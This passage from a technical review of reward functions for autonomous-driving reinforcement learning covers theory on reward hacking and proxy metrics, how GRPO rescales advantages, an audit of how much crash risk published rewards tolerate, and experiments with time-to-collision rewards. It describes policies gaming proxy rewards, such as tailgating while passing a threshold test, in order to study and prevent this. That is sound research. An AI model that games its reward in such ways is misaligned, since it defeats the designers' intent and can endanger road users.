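| Slides along the limit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

At first the policy can speed up without shortening the gap, and both the proxy and the true reward rise. Once it reaches the limit, it can gain speed only by shortening the gap, so the proxy continues to rise but the true reward falls.

Karwowski and colleagues prove a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

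(gain in the proxy) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction vector)

In the example, the proxy's vector has length 1 and sin 53° is 0.8, so the stopping threshold is a rate of 0.8. The first leg gains 3 over a distance of 3, a rate of 1, so training continues. The second leg would gain 5 over a distance of 7.1, a rate of 0.71, so training stops at the limit, where the true reward is highest.

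In their experiments, which used small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of runs. That frequency depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence about driving. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have continued to rise. In the example, if speed were all that mattered, stopping at the limit would forfeit half of the achievable reward.

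The rule protects a policy only if θ is large enough. In the example, a bound of 40° gives sin θ = 0.64, so training continues along the limit and the true reward drops to 6.0.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Estimating θ requires comparing the proxy with the true reward across all possible behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a quantity that is easier to measure, the correlation r between the two rewards over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is called r-correlated if r is positive. The two rewards may still differ by any amount outside the base policy's usual behaviour. The paper defines reward hacking as the case where a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

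This definition matches how engineers choose metrics, which is by looking at existing driving. It also makes the base policy the threshold, so a trained policy that is mediocre but better than the base policy has not hacked the metric. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a trained policy improves:

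(true gain) ÷ σ ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [(proxy gain) ÷ s − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and s are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under that policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the sum, over every situation and action, of the squared change in frequency divided by the old frequency.

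The proof rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain then has variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can raise the average of this unexplained part by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

Suppose that following at under 10 m makes up 1% of the base policy's driving and 10% of the trained policy's, with everything else reduced in proportion. Then χ² is 0.82 and its square root is 0.90. With r = 0.8, the subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54. If the proxy rose by 0.7 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2 standard deviations. With r = 0.3, the subtracted term is 0.86, and the same proxy gain does not guarantee that the true reward rose.

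A correlation as low as 0.3 is plausible, given how weakly FutureRisk and RSS tracked the reference measures for collision-free drives, although those results are not estimates of r.

The bound also suggests how to train. Maximising its right-hand side amounts to maximising

proxy − s × √(1 − r²) × √χ²

which has the same form as the usual RL objective with a penalty for leaving a reference policy, except that the theory supplies the penalty's weight. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalty in several simulations, one of them a traffic-control task. They also prove that an improvement isn't always available: in some environments a policy exists that is better on both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive. Training on the bound then still prevents hacking but may leave the policy no better than the base.

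### Assumptions that driving breaks

Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al. assume a finite number of situations and actions, whereas positions and speeds in driving vary continuously. This is probably the least serious mismatch, since Laidlaw et al. make the same assumption for simplicity and state that their results extend easily to infinite spaces.

The theorems also require the total reward to be a sum of rewards from each moment, each depending only on the current situation and action. PDMS satisfies this if one treats the whole four-second plan as a single action. Bench2Drive's Driving Score does not, because its penalties multiply. Running a red light lowers the score by 30 points on an otherwise perfect route, but by only 18 if the car has already hit a vehicle. Engineers could fix this by including the penalties so far in the description of the situation.

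A worse problem is that the theorems compare two rewards in a single fixed environment. During NAVSIM training, other road users repeat their recorded movements, while on a real road they brake, yield or misjudge the car's intentions. A policy could therefore earn a high true reward in replayed traffic and still drive badly in real traffic, and the angle or correlation between the two rewards would not reveal this.

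Laidlaw and colleagues' bound also requires that the trained policy only do things the base policy sometimes does. If the base is recorded human driving, a policy that makes an emergency swerve no recorded driver made has infinite χ² divergence from the base, even if the swerve would save a life. Crashes are also so rare in recordings that r would be determined almost entirely by ordinary driving.

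The effect of penalising departures from the reference policy also depends on how long the learned policy drives during training. If each scene ends after a single plan, keeping the policy's plans close to the reference policy's is enough to keep its overall behaviour close. In closed-loop driving, a slight change of steering can lead to situations the reference policy never meets. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on actions then fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. The penalties common in RL usually compare only actions, so this result is a reason for caution about them.

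Nobody knows θ or r for a driving metric, but r is more realistic to estimate because human raters could judge a sample of drives by the base policy. The recorded-driving tests are useful here because a correlation found in them can help decide how far a policy may safely move from the recorded drivers.

### Regions where the score has no slope

A metric can also fail by giving no guidance at all. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, analyse this by splitting the effect of a behaviour on the score into two factors:

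slope of the score = (effect of the term on the score) × (effect of the behaviour on the term)

If either factor is zero, changing the behaviour does not change the score. The first factor is zero when the score omits the term, as PDMS does with driving direction. The second is zero inside the passing region of a pass-or-fail term such as TTC.

The gates create another flat region. The effect of progress on PDMS is NC × DAC × 5 ÷ 12, which is zero if either gate is zero. If a plan hits a pedestrian, changing its progress, comfort or TTC doesn't affect its score, and neither does hitting the pedestrian at a lower speed.

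Zhu and colleagues identify a third cause, the simulated controller that turns a plan into motion. It may smooth out a wobble in the plan before the score is computed, so that very different plans produce similar motion.

Such flat regions are common in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' NAVSIM tests, plans failed the comfort term only 0.14% of the time. They also examined the candidate paths of the planner DiffusionDrive v2 on 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of these scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS although their headings wobbled by different amounts.

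RL can learn from a threshold despite its zero slope, because it compares sampled plans and some may fall on the failing side. Suppose a gap of at least 20 m passes, and the policy's plans scatter around the gap it aims for with a standard deviation of 2 m. Aiming for 21 m instead of 20 m raises the pass rate by 19 percentage points. The same one-metre increase adds 9 points from 22 m and 0.1 points from 26 m. Training therefore produces a margin of a few metres, but its size depends on how much the policy's plans vary, not on how much room is safe. If training also makes the plans more alike, as it often does, the margin can shrink.

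*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For a given input, the size of the expected training update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards raised to the power ⅔. If the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 1,000, this limit shrinks by a factor of 100, even if the rewards are far below the best achievable. The paper studies language models, but the proof relies on the way they choose each piece of output from a fixed list, and some driving planners build their paths the same way.

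### Small differences after group normalisation

The popular RL method that compares each plan's score with its group's average is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It also divides by the group's standard deviation to get the plan's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (plan's score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

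Take groups of eight plans. The table compares GRPO's advantages with those from subtracting the mean without dividing.

| Scores in the group | Lowest plan, GRPO | Lowest plan, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven at 1.00, one at 0.99 | −2.65 | −0.009 |
| Seven at 1.00, one at 0 | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| Four at 1.00, four at 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Eight at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal scores give no learning signal, even if all eight plans crash. If seven plans score 1 and one scores 0.99, the mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the lower-scoring plan's advantage is −0.00875 ÷ 0.0033 = −2.65. If that plan had scored 0, its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both be 100 times larger, and its advantage would still be −2.65. Under a reward with a graded comfort term, a slightly rougher ride could therefore affect the policy as much as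 a crash. The comfort term in PDMS is pass-or-fail, but a plan with 2.4% less progress would lose the same 0.01.

GRPO also discourages a lone crash in a group of eight plans more than twice as strongly as it discourages each crash when four of the eight plans crash. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a difficulty bias, in which scenes that are almost always easy or almost always hard get larger advantages than evenly split ones. However, only the rare plan gets the larger advantage, and the group's absolute advantages sum to more for an even split (8) than for a seven-to-one split (5.3).

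*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares it with DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Discarding them saves computation but gives the policy no information about which of eight equally scored plans is best.

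### Two driving policies trained without the division

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered the difficulty bias in *NoRD* when they trained a driving policy built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text. The policy assembles its path by choosing from 2,048 half-second segments taken from recorded driving. They first trained it to copy human driving on 80,000 NAVSIM samples, far fewer than comparable policies use, and it reached a PDMS of 76.66.

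They then sampled eight plans per scene to see how the rewards varied. In scenes with an average score above 0.8 or below 0.15, the eight plans scored nearly alike. Most scenes, including many with sharp turns, averaged between 0.2 and 0.65, and their plans' scores varied widely. GRPO barely improved these scenes and mostly raised the scores of scenes that were already close to perfect. The overall PDMS rose only to 77.18 with GRPO, compared with 85.62 with Dr. GRPO.

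The reward in both cases was mainly PDMS, with smaller terms for producing a path of the right length and format. Rawal and colleagues' recipe limits the size of updates asymmetrically and has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The segment list is a weak substitute for that penalty because each half-second of a path resembles something a human did, though the whole path may not.

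The same division had a more worrying effect in *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025), which trained a planner on a reward with collision and drivable-area gates. After imitation learning, nearly 80% of the planner's groups contained no safety violation, so the plans in those groups differed only in less important ways, such as comfort. GRPO enlarged those differences until they were comparable to those between safe plans and crashes. *Plan-R1* replaced the group's standard deviation with a fixed constant, so a crash still counts 100 times as much as a loss of 0.01. The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100, with the other road users replaying recorded movements.

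| Score | Imitation only | With GRPO | With a fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Collision avoidance | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |
| Speed-limit compliance | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Comfort | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.62 |

GRPO improved the overall score but made the planner slightly worse at avoiding collisions, even though a collision reduced the reward to zero. The gains came in speed-limit compliance and progress, not comfort. With the fixed constant, collision avoidance was 3.45 points higher than with GRPO, but most of the gain in progress disappeared. A designer can therefore set reward weights carefully and still get the wrong priorities, because the training method may rescale the weights.

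Apart from the constant, this calculation of advantages is the same as Dr. GRPO's. Without the division, however, small differences in score produce small updates, so a policy that rarely fails will learn little about driving more smoothly or leaving more room. This emphasis on failures is right while the policy still crashes, but it makes saturation more of a problem once it stops crashing.

### How gaming differs from saturation

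If a policy is gaming a metric, more training makes its behaviour worse. A saturated metric instead stops distinguishing better behaviour from worse, so which the policy learns depends on another term of the reward, a penalty for departing from human driving, a habit from imitation learning, or chance. Zhu and colleagues write that "score insensitivity permits a mismatch", but it does not make one inevitable. For example, saturation does no harm if the policy keeps a human following distance because nothing pushes it away from one.

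*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that gaming and slow learning are mathematically separate problems. It defines a reward's accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the reward ranks correctly. Low accuracy makes gaming possible. But the paper proves that even a perfectly accurate reward can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs a policy is likely to produce, and that a much less accurate reward can then raise the true reward faster. How much the scores vary also depends on the policy. A metric that works well for training a clumsy planner may provide almost no training signal for a good one, because nearly all of the good planner's plans pass.

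A policy can game a composite score when one term saturates. Suppose a reward adds distance travelled to a pass-or-fail TTC term, and a car is following another at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m. If the car gradually closes the gap to 5 m and then matches the leader's speed, it can pass TTC throughout and travel 15 m further than if it had kept the 20 m gap. The TTC term is the same either way, so tailgating earns the higher reward. PDMS limits this incentive by giving no credit for progress beyond what its rule-based planner achieves.

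A gamed metric needs a new term or a different weighting, and keeping the policy closer to human driving can limit the damage. A saturated metric may only need a finer scale, provided that the finer differences track safety. Repeating the training from several random starting points can help distinguish the two problems. If the metric rewards a harmful behaviour, most runs should move towards that behaviour as their scores rise, whereas runs trained on a saturated metric may end up driving differently with the same score.

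## Audits of driving reward functions without training a policy

Anyone with a reward function's formula can look for faults before training a policy by calculating the reward it gives to drives whose quality nobody disputes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for RL publications on driving from 2017 to 2020, reviewing 19 and studying 10 of them closely. They wrote to the researchers for details that the papers left out. The audit has eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

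| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour rather than outcomes, without a guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 publications reward behaviour, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse but that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crash risk than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
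| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of a trained policy that the reward encourages | 1 clear case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward omits | no count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjusting the reward until the trained policy looks good | all 8 publications whose researchers described their process |
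| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the time limit or what ends a drive | 9 of 10 publications |

Trial and error may explain why the audit found so few loopholes, since designers would have noticed the obvious ones and changed the reward. But trial and error only shows that the reward works with one training method and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train longer with the final reward than they did while adjusting it, which gives the policy more opportunity to find loopholes the designers never saw.

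### Crashing halfway or never leaving

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions were apparently impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher score.

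The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is one of the seven audited. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained. It deducts up to 2 points for leaving the lane and at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes after 500 m therefore earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, and a parked car earns 0. The table compares this reward with three others from the audit.

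| Reward | Crash halfway | Never leaving | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, *CIRL* (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the roundabout reward, a collision costs 10 points, about as much as the car earns in 0.2 seconds at the best-paid speed.

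These totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but the margins are wide enough that other plausible assumptions would rarely change the ranking. With the CARLA reward, even crashing ten metres into the trip would score higher than staying parked. One of the seven failures is less serious than it looks because that reward was for a racing game.

### How much crash risk a reward accepts

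Ranking the two drives correctly is a low bar, so the third check asks how likely a crash can be before driving scores worse on average than staying put. If G is the total reward of a drive, the break-even point is the probability p of completing the trip for which

G(never leaving) = p × G(whole trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash halfway)

The junction reward passed the preference check. It deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 s that passes and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A crossing takes about 4 s, so a successful one earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and one that ends in a crash halfway earns −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 1. The equation becomes

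−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than waiting as long as fewer than 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. As each crossing is about 20 m long, this amounts to one collision every 0.11 km.

The result also depends on the time limit. In the same study, the limit was 60 s at junctions where something blocks the car's view. Waiting there carries a penalty of 3, which by the same arithmetic gives an accepted crash rate of 35%. The accepted crash rate is thus highest at the junctions where a driver most needs to be careful.

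Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that nine reward functions allow with those of human drivers in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest reward function would allow a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

The factor of 2,000 probably exaggerates the problem, because the strictest reward comes from a study of driving through crowds, on maps 40 m across that each contain a single junction or curve, and because human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police. The accepted risk per attempt is a fairer measure, but even under the strictest reward it is about one crash in every 26 drives, which is still far too high.

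The audit adds up rewards without discounting, although most of the studies discounted later rewards during training. This makes little difference for the junction reward, where the accepted crash rate is about 13% with the study's own discount of 1% per step.

### Outcomes and the behaviour that usually accompanies them

A designer could fix these two failures by changing the weights. The first check concerns what the reward terms measure. Some measure outcomes people care about, such as arriving, avoiding injury or saving fuel. Others reward behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Researchers call the second practice reward shaping and use it because the important outcomes often come only at the end of a drive, which gives an untrained policy little to learn from.

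Outcome terms can also conflict, but trading one off against another may be right. A fuel cost discourages acceleration, but a correctly weighted one will almost never stop a car from accelerating out of danger, because avoiding a collision matters far more than saving fuel. With a shaping term, a policy can raise its score while its overall driving gets worse. One reward in the audit penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another kept a racing car near the middle of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this prevented it from taking the best line.

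Knox and colleagues classify rewards for keeping a distance from other vehicles as shaping. The same reasoning applies to rewards for TTC and for headway, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, because a short TTC injures nobody unless a collision follows. But late braking frightens passengers even when it turns out to be safe, and the audit counts passengers' experience as a genuine outcome. A small penalty for a short TTC could therefore be justified as an outcome term, but a large one rests on the assumption that TTC predicts crashes.

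Some forms of shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The standard method rewards every rise in some quantity and penalises every fall by the same amount. Over a whole drive, the rises and falls cancel except for the difference between the start and the end, which the designer can hold constant. A TTC term of this kind could speed up learning, but it could not make the finished policy keep a longer distance than the rest of the reward already favours. A designer who wants a longer distance has to make TTC a permanent part of the objective, as PDMS does, and give up the guarantee.

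Of the ten closely studied publications, eight used shaping. None of the eight identified which part of the reward was the true objective and which was shaping, and none discussed any guarantee. Most also reported only other measures, such as success rates, and not the total reward their policies earned. This makes it hard to tell whether a policy that crashed often had learned badly or had correctly learned a bad reward.

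### The same checks applied to PDMS and other recent scores

The audit predates PDMS, so the following calculation is new and not a published result. In a scene where the car is stationary and could safely move off, standing still loses only the progress term and scores 7 ÷ 12. A collision with another road user scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 1, so PDMS passes the preference check.

Its tolerance for risk is another matter. If q is the chance of a collision, driving and standing still score equally when

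7 ÷ 12 = (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0

so q is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. A policy that maximised its expected score, and could only choose between driving and standing still, would accept a crash chance of up to 42% in a four-second scene. With EPDMS, standing still scores 11 ÷ 16 and the limit is 31%. For hitting a static object the PDMS limit is higher, because such a collision only halves the score. It is 83% if the plan passes every other term, and 59% if it also fails the TTC term.

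A real policy can also drive more slowly, which makes the choice less stark. Giving up a tenth of the available progress lowers the score by 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.042. If slowing down by that much would remove the collision risk, doing so raises the expected PDMS whenever the risk is above 4.2%. But a 4.2% risk in every scene would mean a crash about every 96 seconds, or roughly one per kilometre at 36 km/h.

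The TTC term removes this tolerance when the fast plan would violate the TTC margin even without a collision. The plan's best possible score is then (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 12, the same as for standing still, so any crash risk makes its expected score lower than that of standing still. The term doesn't have this effect when the danger does not show up in TTC beforehand, for example when a pedestrian may step out from behind a van.

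Closed-loop scores that multiply by the share of the route completed fail even the preference check. On Bench2Drive, a car that never leaves scores 0, while one that hits a vehicle halfway and gets no further scores 50 × 0.60 = 30. The HUGSIM simulator's score, described in *Latent-WAM* (2026), has the same problem because it multiplies the average score over the drive by route completion. An otherwise clean drive that ends in a crash halfway gets nearly 0.5, and a parked car gets 0. Such scores are reasonable for comparing planners that all have to attempt the route, but they are a bad basis for a reward if the policy might face situations where it should wait.

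Some recent rewards for self-play, in which many copies of a policy learn by driving among one another, are similarly lenient. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal adds 1, a collision subtracts 0.75, and the drive continues after a collision. An agent that crashes once and then arrives gets 0.25, more than it would get for staying put. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward with a more complex one. Both give 2 for reaching the goal, but the collision penalty is 0.5 in the simple reward and 3 in the complex one. If the penalty applies once, the crash ends the drive, and the smaller terms are ignored, the accepted crash rates are 80% and 40%. The formula includes a TTC term, but it is switched off in both versions.

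In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) made the collision penalty depend on speed and multiplied it by a random weight between 0 and 1. At the highest weight, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2 points, which equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints. At weights near 0, the penalty is almost zero. The average crash penalty is therefore a poor summary of this reward, and an auditor would have to examine the weight that the designers choose when they use the policy.

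These calculations show which behaviour perfect training would produce, so actual trained policies may not crash this often. A policy that starts from imitation learning may never try the riskiest plans, and training may stop long before it finds the best-scoring behaviour.

### Reviews of later rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same faults in later work. Most of the rewards add up their terms without any way to resolve conflicts between safety and progress. The review describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but a policy penalized for every second may eventually score higher by crashing. Under the junction reward, which deducts 0.05 per second, this would happen after about 200 seconds if there were no time limit.

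The review's main criticism of safety terms is that many rewards penalise collisions but not near misses. It therefore recommends combining a collision penalty that depends on severity with a dense term based on a measure such as time to collision (TTC) or headway, which gives feedback throughout the drive. It considers TTC the better risk signal because a short TTC calls for an immediate response, while a short headway may not. That is a good argument for using TTC in emergency braking, but in everyday following, headway has the advantage of detecting tailgating even when both cars are travelling at the same speed.

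Few designers had followed this advice by the time of the next large review. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered around 100 papers that used CARLA. The most common reward terms were collisions, speed control and distance from the lane centre. The review cites about 70 studies with a collision penalty, but only two with a TTC penalty and one with a headway reward. It also criticises combining several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them.

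Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues followed their 2024 review with *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which tested a dense risk term by training policies to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. The term is based on RSS distances, and on TTC for vehicles with crossing paths. The table gives the share of drives with each outcome in lighter and heavier traffic.

| Reward | Collisions, lighter | Off-road, lighter | Collisions, heavier | Off-road, heavier |
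|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| With driving style and comfort added | 35.5% | 0.2% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| With the risk term also added | 19.6% | 7.3% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

The risk term prevented many collisions, but it made the car leave the road far more often than the second reward did. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Fewer drives failed overall, so the term was worth adding. Still, a policy that swerves off the road to keep its distance shows the kind of side effect that makes it important to distinguish outcomes from shaping.

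In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues also doubt that the eight checks are practical on a large scale. Two abstract drives are easy to compare, but nobody, they argue, can search by hand for every undesirable behaviour a reward might encourage. They suggest software that generates critical traffic situations as a first step towards automatic checks. Such software would help to find loopholes, but the preference and risk checks need only a few lines of arithmetic, so a designer has little reason to skip them.

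### Whether strict penalties teach a car not to move

A stricter reward would need a very large collision penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for preventing one death. If a completed trip is worth $20, driving is worthwhile only when the chance of a fatal crash is below about 1 in 580,000. To apply the same risk tolerance to a single PDMS scene, a fatal collision would have to score about −242,000, but the PDMS formula cannot go below 0.

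The usual objection is that such a penalty would teach a policy to stay parked. An untrained policy crashes so often that not driving is its best option, and once it stops moving it gains no more experience. In 11 studies cited by Delavari and colleagues, designers guard against this by ending a training drive when the car stays still for too long. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that giving progress the lowest weight can produce a policy that never moves. In a milder case reported in *CaRL* (2025), a policy trained on an older reward learned early on to wait at green lights, where it ran no risk of a collision.

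Knox and colleagues reply that the training method should handle this problem, and that the reward should still reflect how bad a crash is. They propose starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The lower penalty is temporary, so it does not distort the final objective.

Suppose staying parked earns 0, a completed trip earns 1 and a crash earns −K. Driving then earns more than staying parked only if K is below 1 for a policy that crashes on half its trips, below 49 for one that crashes on 2%, and below 9,999 for one that crashes on 1 in 10,000. Planners that have already learned from human driving can therefore be trained with much larger crash penalties than the untrained policies in the older studies, without learning to stay parked. But a policy that almost never crashes gets almost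 no feedback from a crash penalty, which is the best reason for adding a dense TTC or headway term, at least during training.

A training run in *BXRL* (2026) illustrates how a fixed collision penalty can be too strong early in training and too weak later. The policy first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Once it could survive most drives, it sped up and collided with other vehicles more often, because the added reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes.

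## Training experiments with time-to-collision and safe-distance rewards

What a policy learns depends on the training method and the training traffic as well as the reward, so researchers have to train policies and observe how they drive. Most experiments with TTC, headway and RSS rewards report safer driving. However, many measure safety with the same quantity used in the reward, and few train a second policy without the safety term for comparison.

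### A car-following controller with a log(TTC/7) term

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to control a car's speed as it follows another. They used 1,341 stretches of car-following from rush-hour traffic on a freeway near San Francisco and kept 30% of them for testing. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives

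reward = TTC term + headway term − jerk² ÷ 3600

The TTC term is log(TTC ÷ 7) when TTC is between 0 and 7 s, and 0 otherwise. The headway term is a curve fitted to the recorded drivers' headways, which peaks at 0.66 for a headway of about 1.3 s and falls on both sides. The table gives both terms for a car travelling at 20 m/s, taking headway as the gap divided by the speed.

| Gap | TTC term, equal speeds | TTC term, closing at 5 m/s | Headway term |
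|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 | −1.95 | 0.00 |
| 10 m | 0 | −1.25 | 0.07 |
| 25 m | 0 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The TTC term works well when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, because its penalty grows quickly as the gap shrinks. At equal speeds the term is 0 at every gap, so a policy trained on it alone would gain nothing by dropping back from 5 m to 25 m or by catching up after falling 200 m behind. The headway term fixes both problems, since the policy earns 0.66 more at 25 m than at 5 m and almost nothing at a very long gap.

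But the headway term rewards a gap of 60 m hardly more than one of 10 m, although RSS requires 62.6 m at this speed with the example values used earlier. The reward is highest at 25 m, because that was the most common headway on a crowded freeway. The Fuzzy Safety Model gives this gap a PFS of 0.83, where 1 is unsafe. Zhu and colleagues themselves mention that Germany recommends a headway of 1.8 s, and that several American driver-training programmes consider it difficult to follow safely at less than 2 s. A policy that kept a headway of at least 2 s would lose over 40% of the headway reward.

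The trained controller kept its headway between 1 and 2 s. Its average reward levelled off at about 0.64 per step, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to TTC and jerk terms near 0 and a headway term near its maximum. By the end of training, then, the TTC term was saturated in most situations the policy met, and the headway term determined how closely the policy followed the vehicle ahead.

In 8% of the simulated drives the smallest TTC was below 5 s, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers. Headways and jerk also varied less than in the recordings. All three measures come from the reward. The leading car replayed its recorded movements whatever the follower did, and the human drivers were the only baseline. The experiment therefore shows that the policy learned the behavior that was rewarded, but not how much the TTC term contributed. A controller trained only to hold a steady 1.3 s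 headway might also have had few short TTCs.

### Choosing the TTC threshold

Zhu and colleagues chose a TTC threshold of 7 s because 10% of the TTC values in their recordings were lower. Thresholds in the research they cite range from 1.5 to 5 s. The choice greatly affects when a policy starts to react. For a car closing at 5 m/s, a 7 s threshold starts the penalty at a gap of 35 m. *Vision-based DRL Autonomous Driving Agent with Sim2Real Transfer* (2023) uses a similar headway term but a threshold of 1.5 s, so the penalty starts at 7.5 m at the same closing speed.

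In *SAINT-ACC*, Das and Won (2021) took a later version of the 2019 controller, which had a fixed threshold of 4 s, and varied the threshold on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. A lower threshold let traffic move faster but led to more near-collisions, which they defined as a car being less than 2.5 m behind another and still closing in.

Das and Won then trained two networks to work together. One takes traffic density, speeds and similar data as input and outputs a threshold between 0 and 10 s. The other sets the gap between cars, and its reward uses that threshold. Compared with the fixed 4-second version, the adaptive system had 2.6% fewer near-collisions when few cars used it and 42.4% fewer when 80% of cars did. The average reduction was 17.5%, or about seven near-collisions per simulation run. When they removed the network that sets the threshold, most of the improvement disappeared.

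This is reasonable evidence that no single threshold suits all traffic, although the comparison favours the adaptive system. The network that picks thresholds loses 2 points for every near-collision its threshold fails to flag, so it trains on information that the fixed-threshold controller never received. The adaptive system's safety term also adds up the TTC penalties of all cars on the stretch of road, not just its own. A near-collision requires a closing gap, so driving 2 m behind another car at equal speed would not count against either system.

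The study also found that when fewer than about a third of the cars had the system, driving was less comfortable than with no system. Das and Won think that the equipped cars opened gaps for merging traffic and forced the ordinary cars behind them to brake. The ordinary cars followed a standard formula in the SUMO traffic simulator, so real drivers might respond differently. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) addresses this kind of problem by adding the TTC and headway of the car behind to the reward.

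Researchers who use TTC only for evaluation also adjust the threshold to traffic conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Freeway Lane-Change Regulation via Connected Vehicles* (2024) counts a TTC below 1.5 s as a conflict in most of its simulations, but uses 5 s in congestion, where speeds are low and gaps are small. A designer can also choose the threshold after training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives each simulated car a random threshold between 0 and 10 s during training and deducts 0.1 points for each step the car's TTC is below it. The policy receives the threshold as an input, so in principle one network can learn many levels of caution.

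### A TTC penalty with a fixed cost for crashing

Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, trained a controller that follows other cars and obeys traffic lights. Its TTC term is

(TTC ÷ 4)² − 1

below 4 s and 0 above. Unlike the logarithm, this penalty can't exceed 1, and it is steepest at the threshold instead of near a crash. A fall in TTC from 4 to 3 s costs 0.44, but a fall from 1 s to half a second costs only 0.05. The term therefore gives the policy little reason to prefer a narrow escape to an even narrower one. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty of −50 for a collision, since a policy can still crash despite the TTC term, above all early in training.

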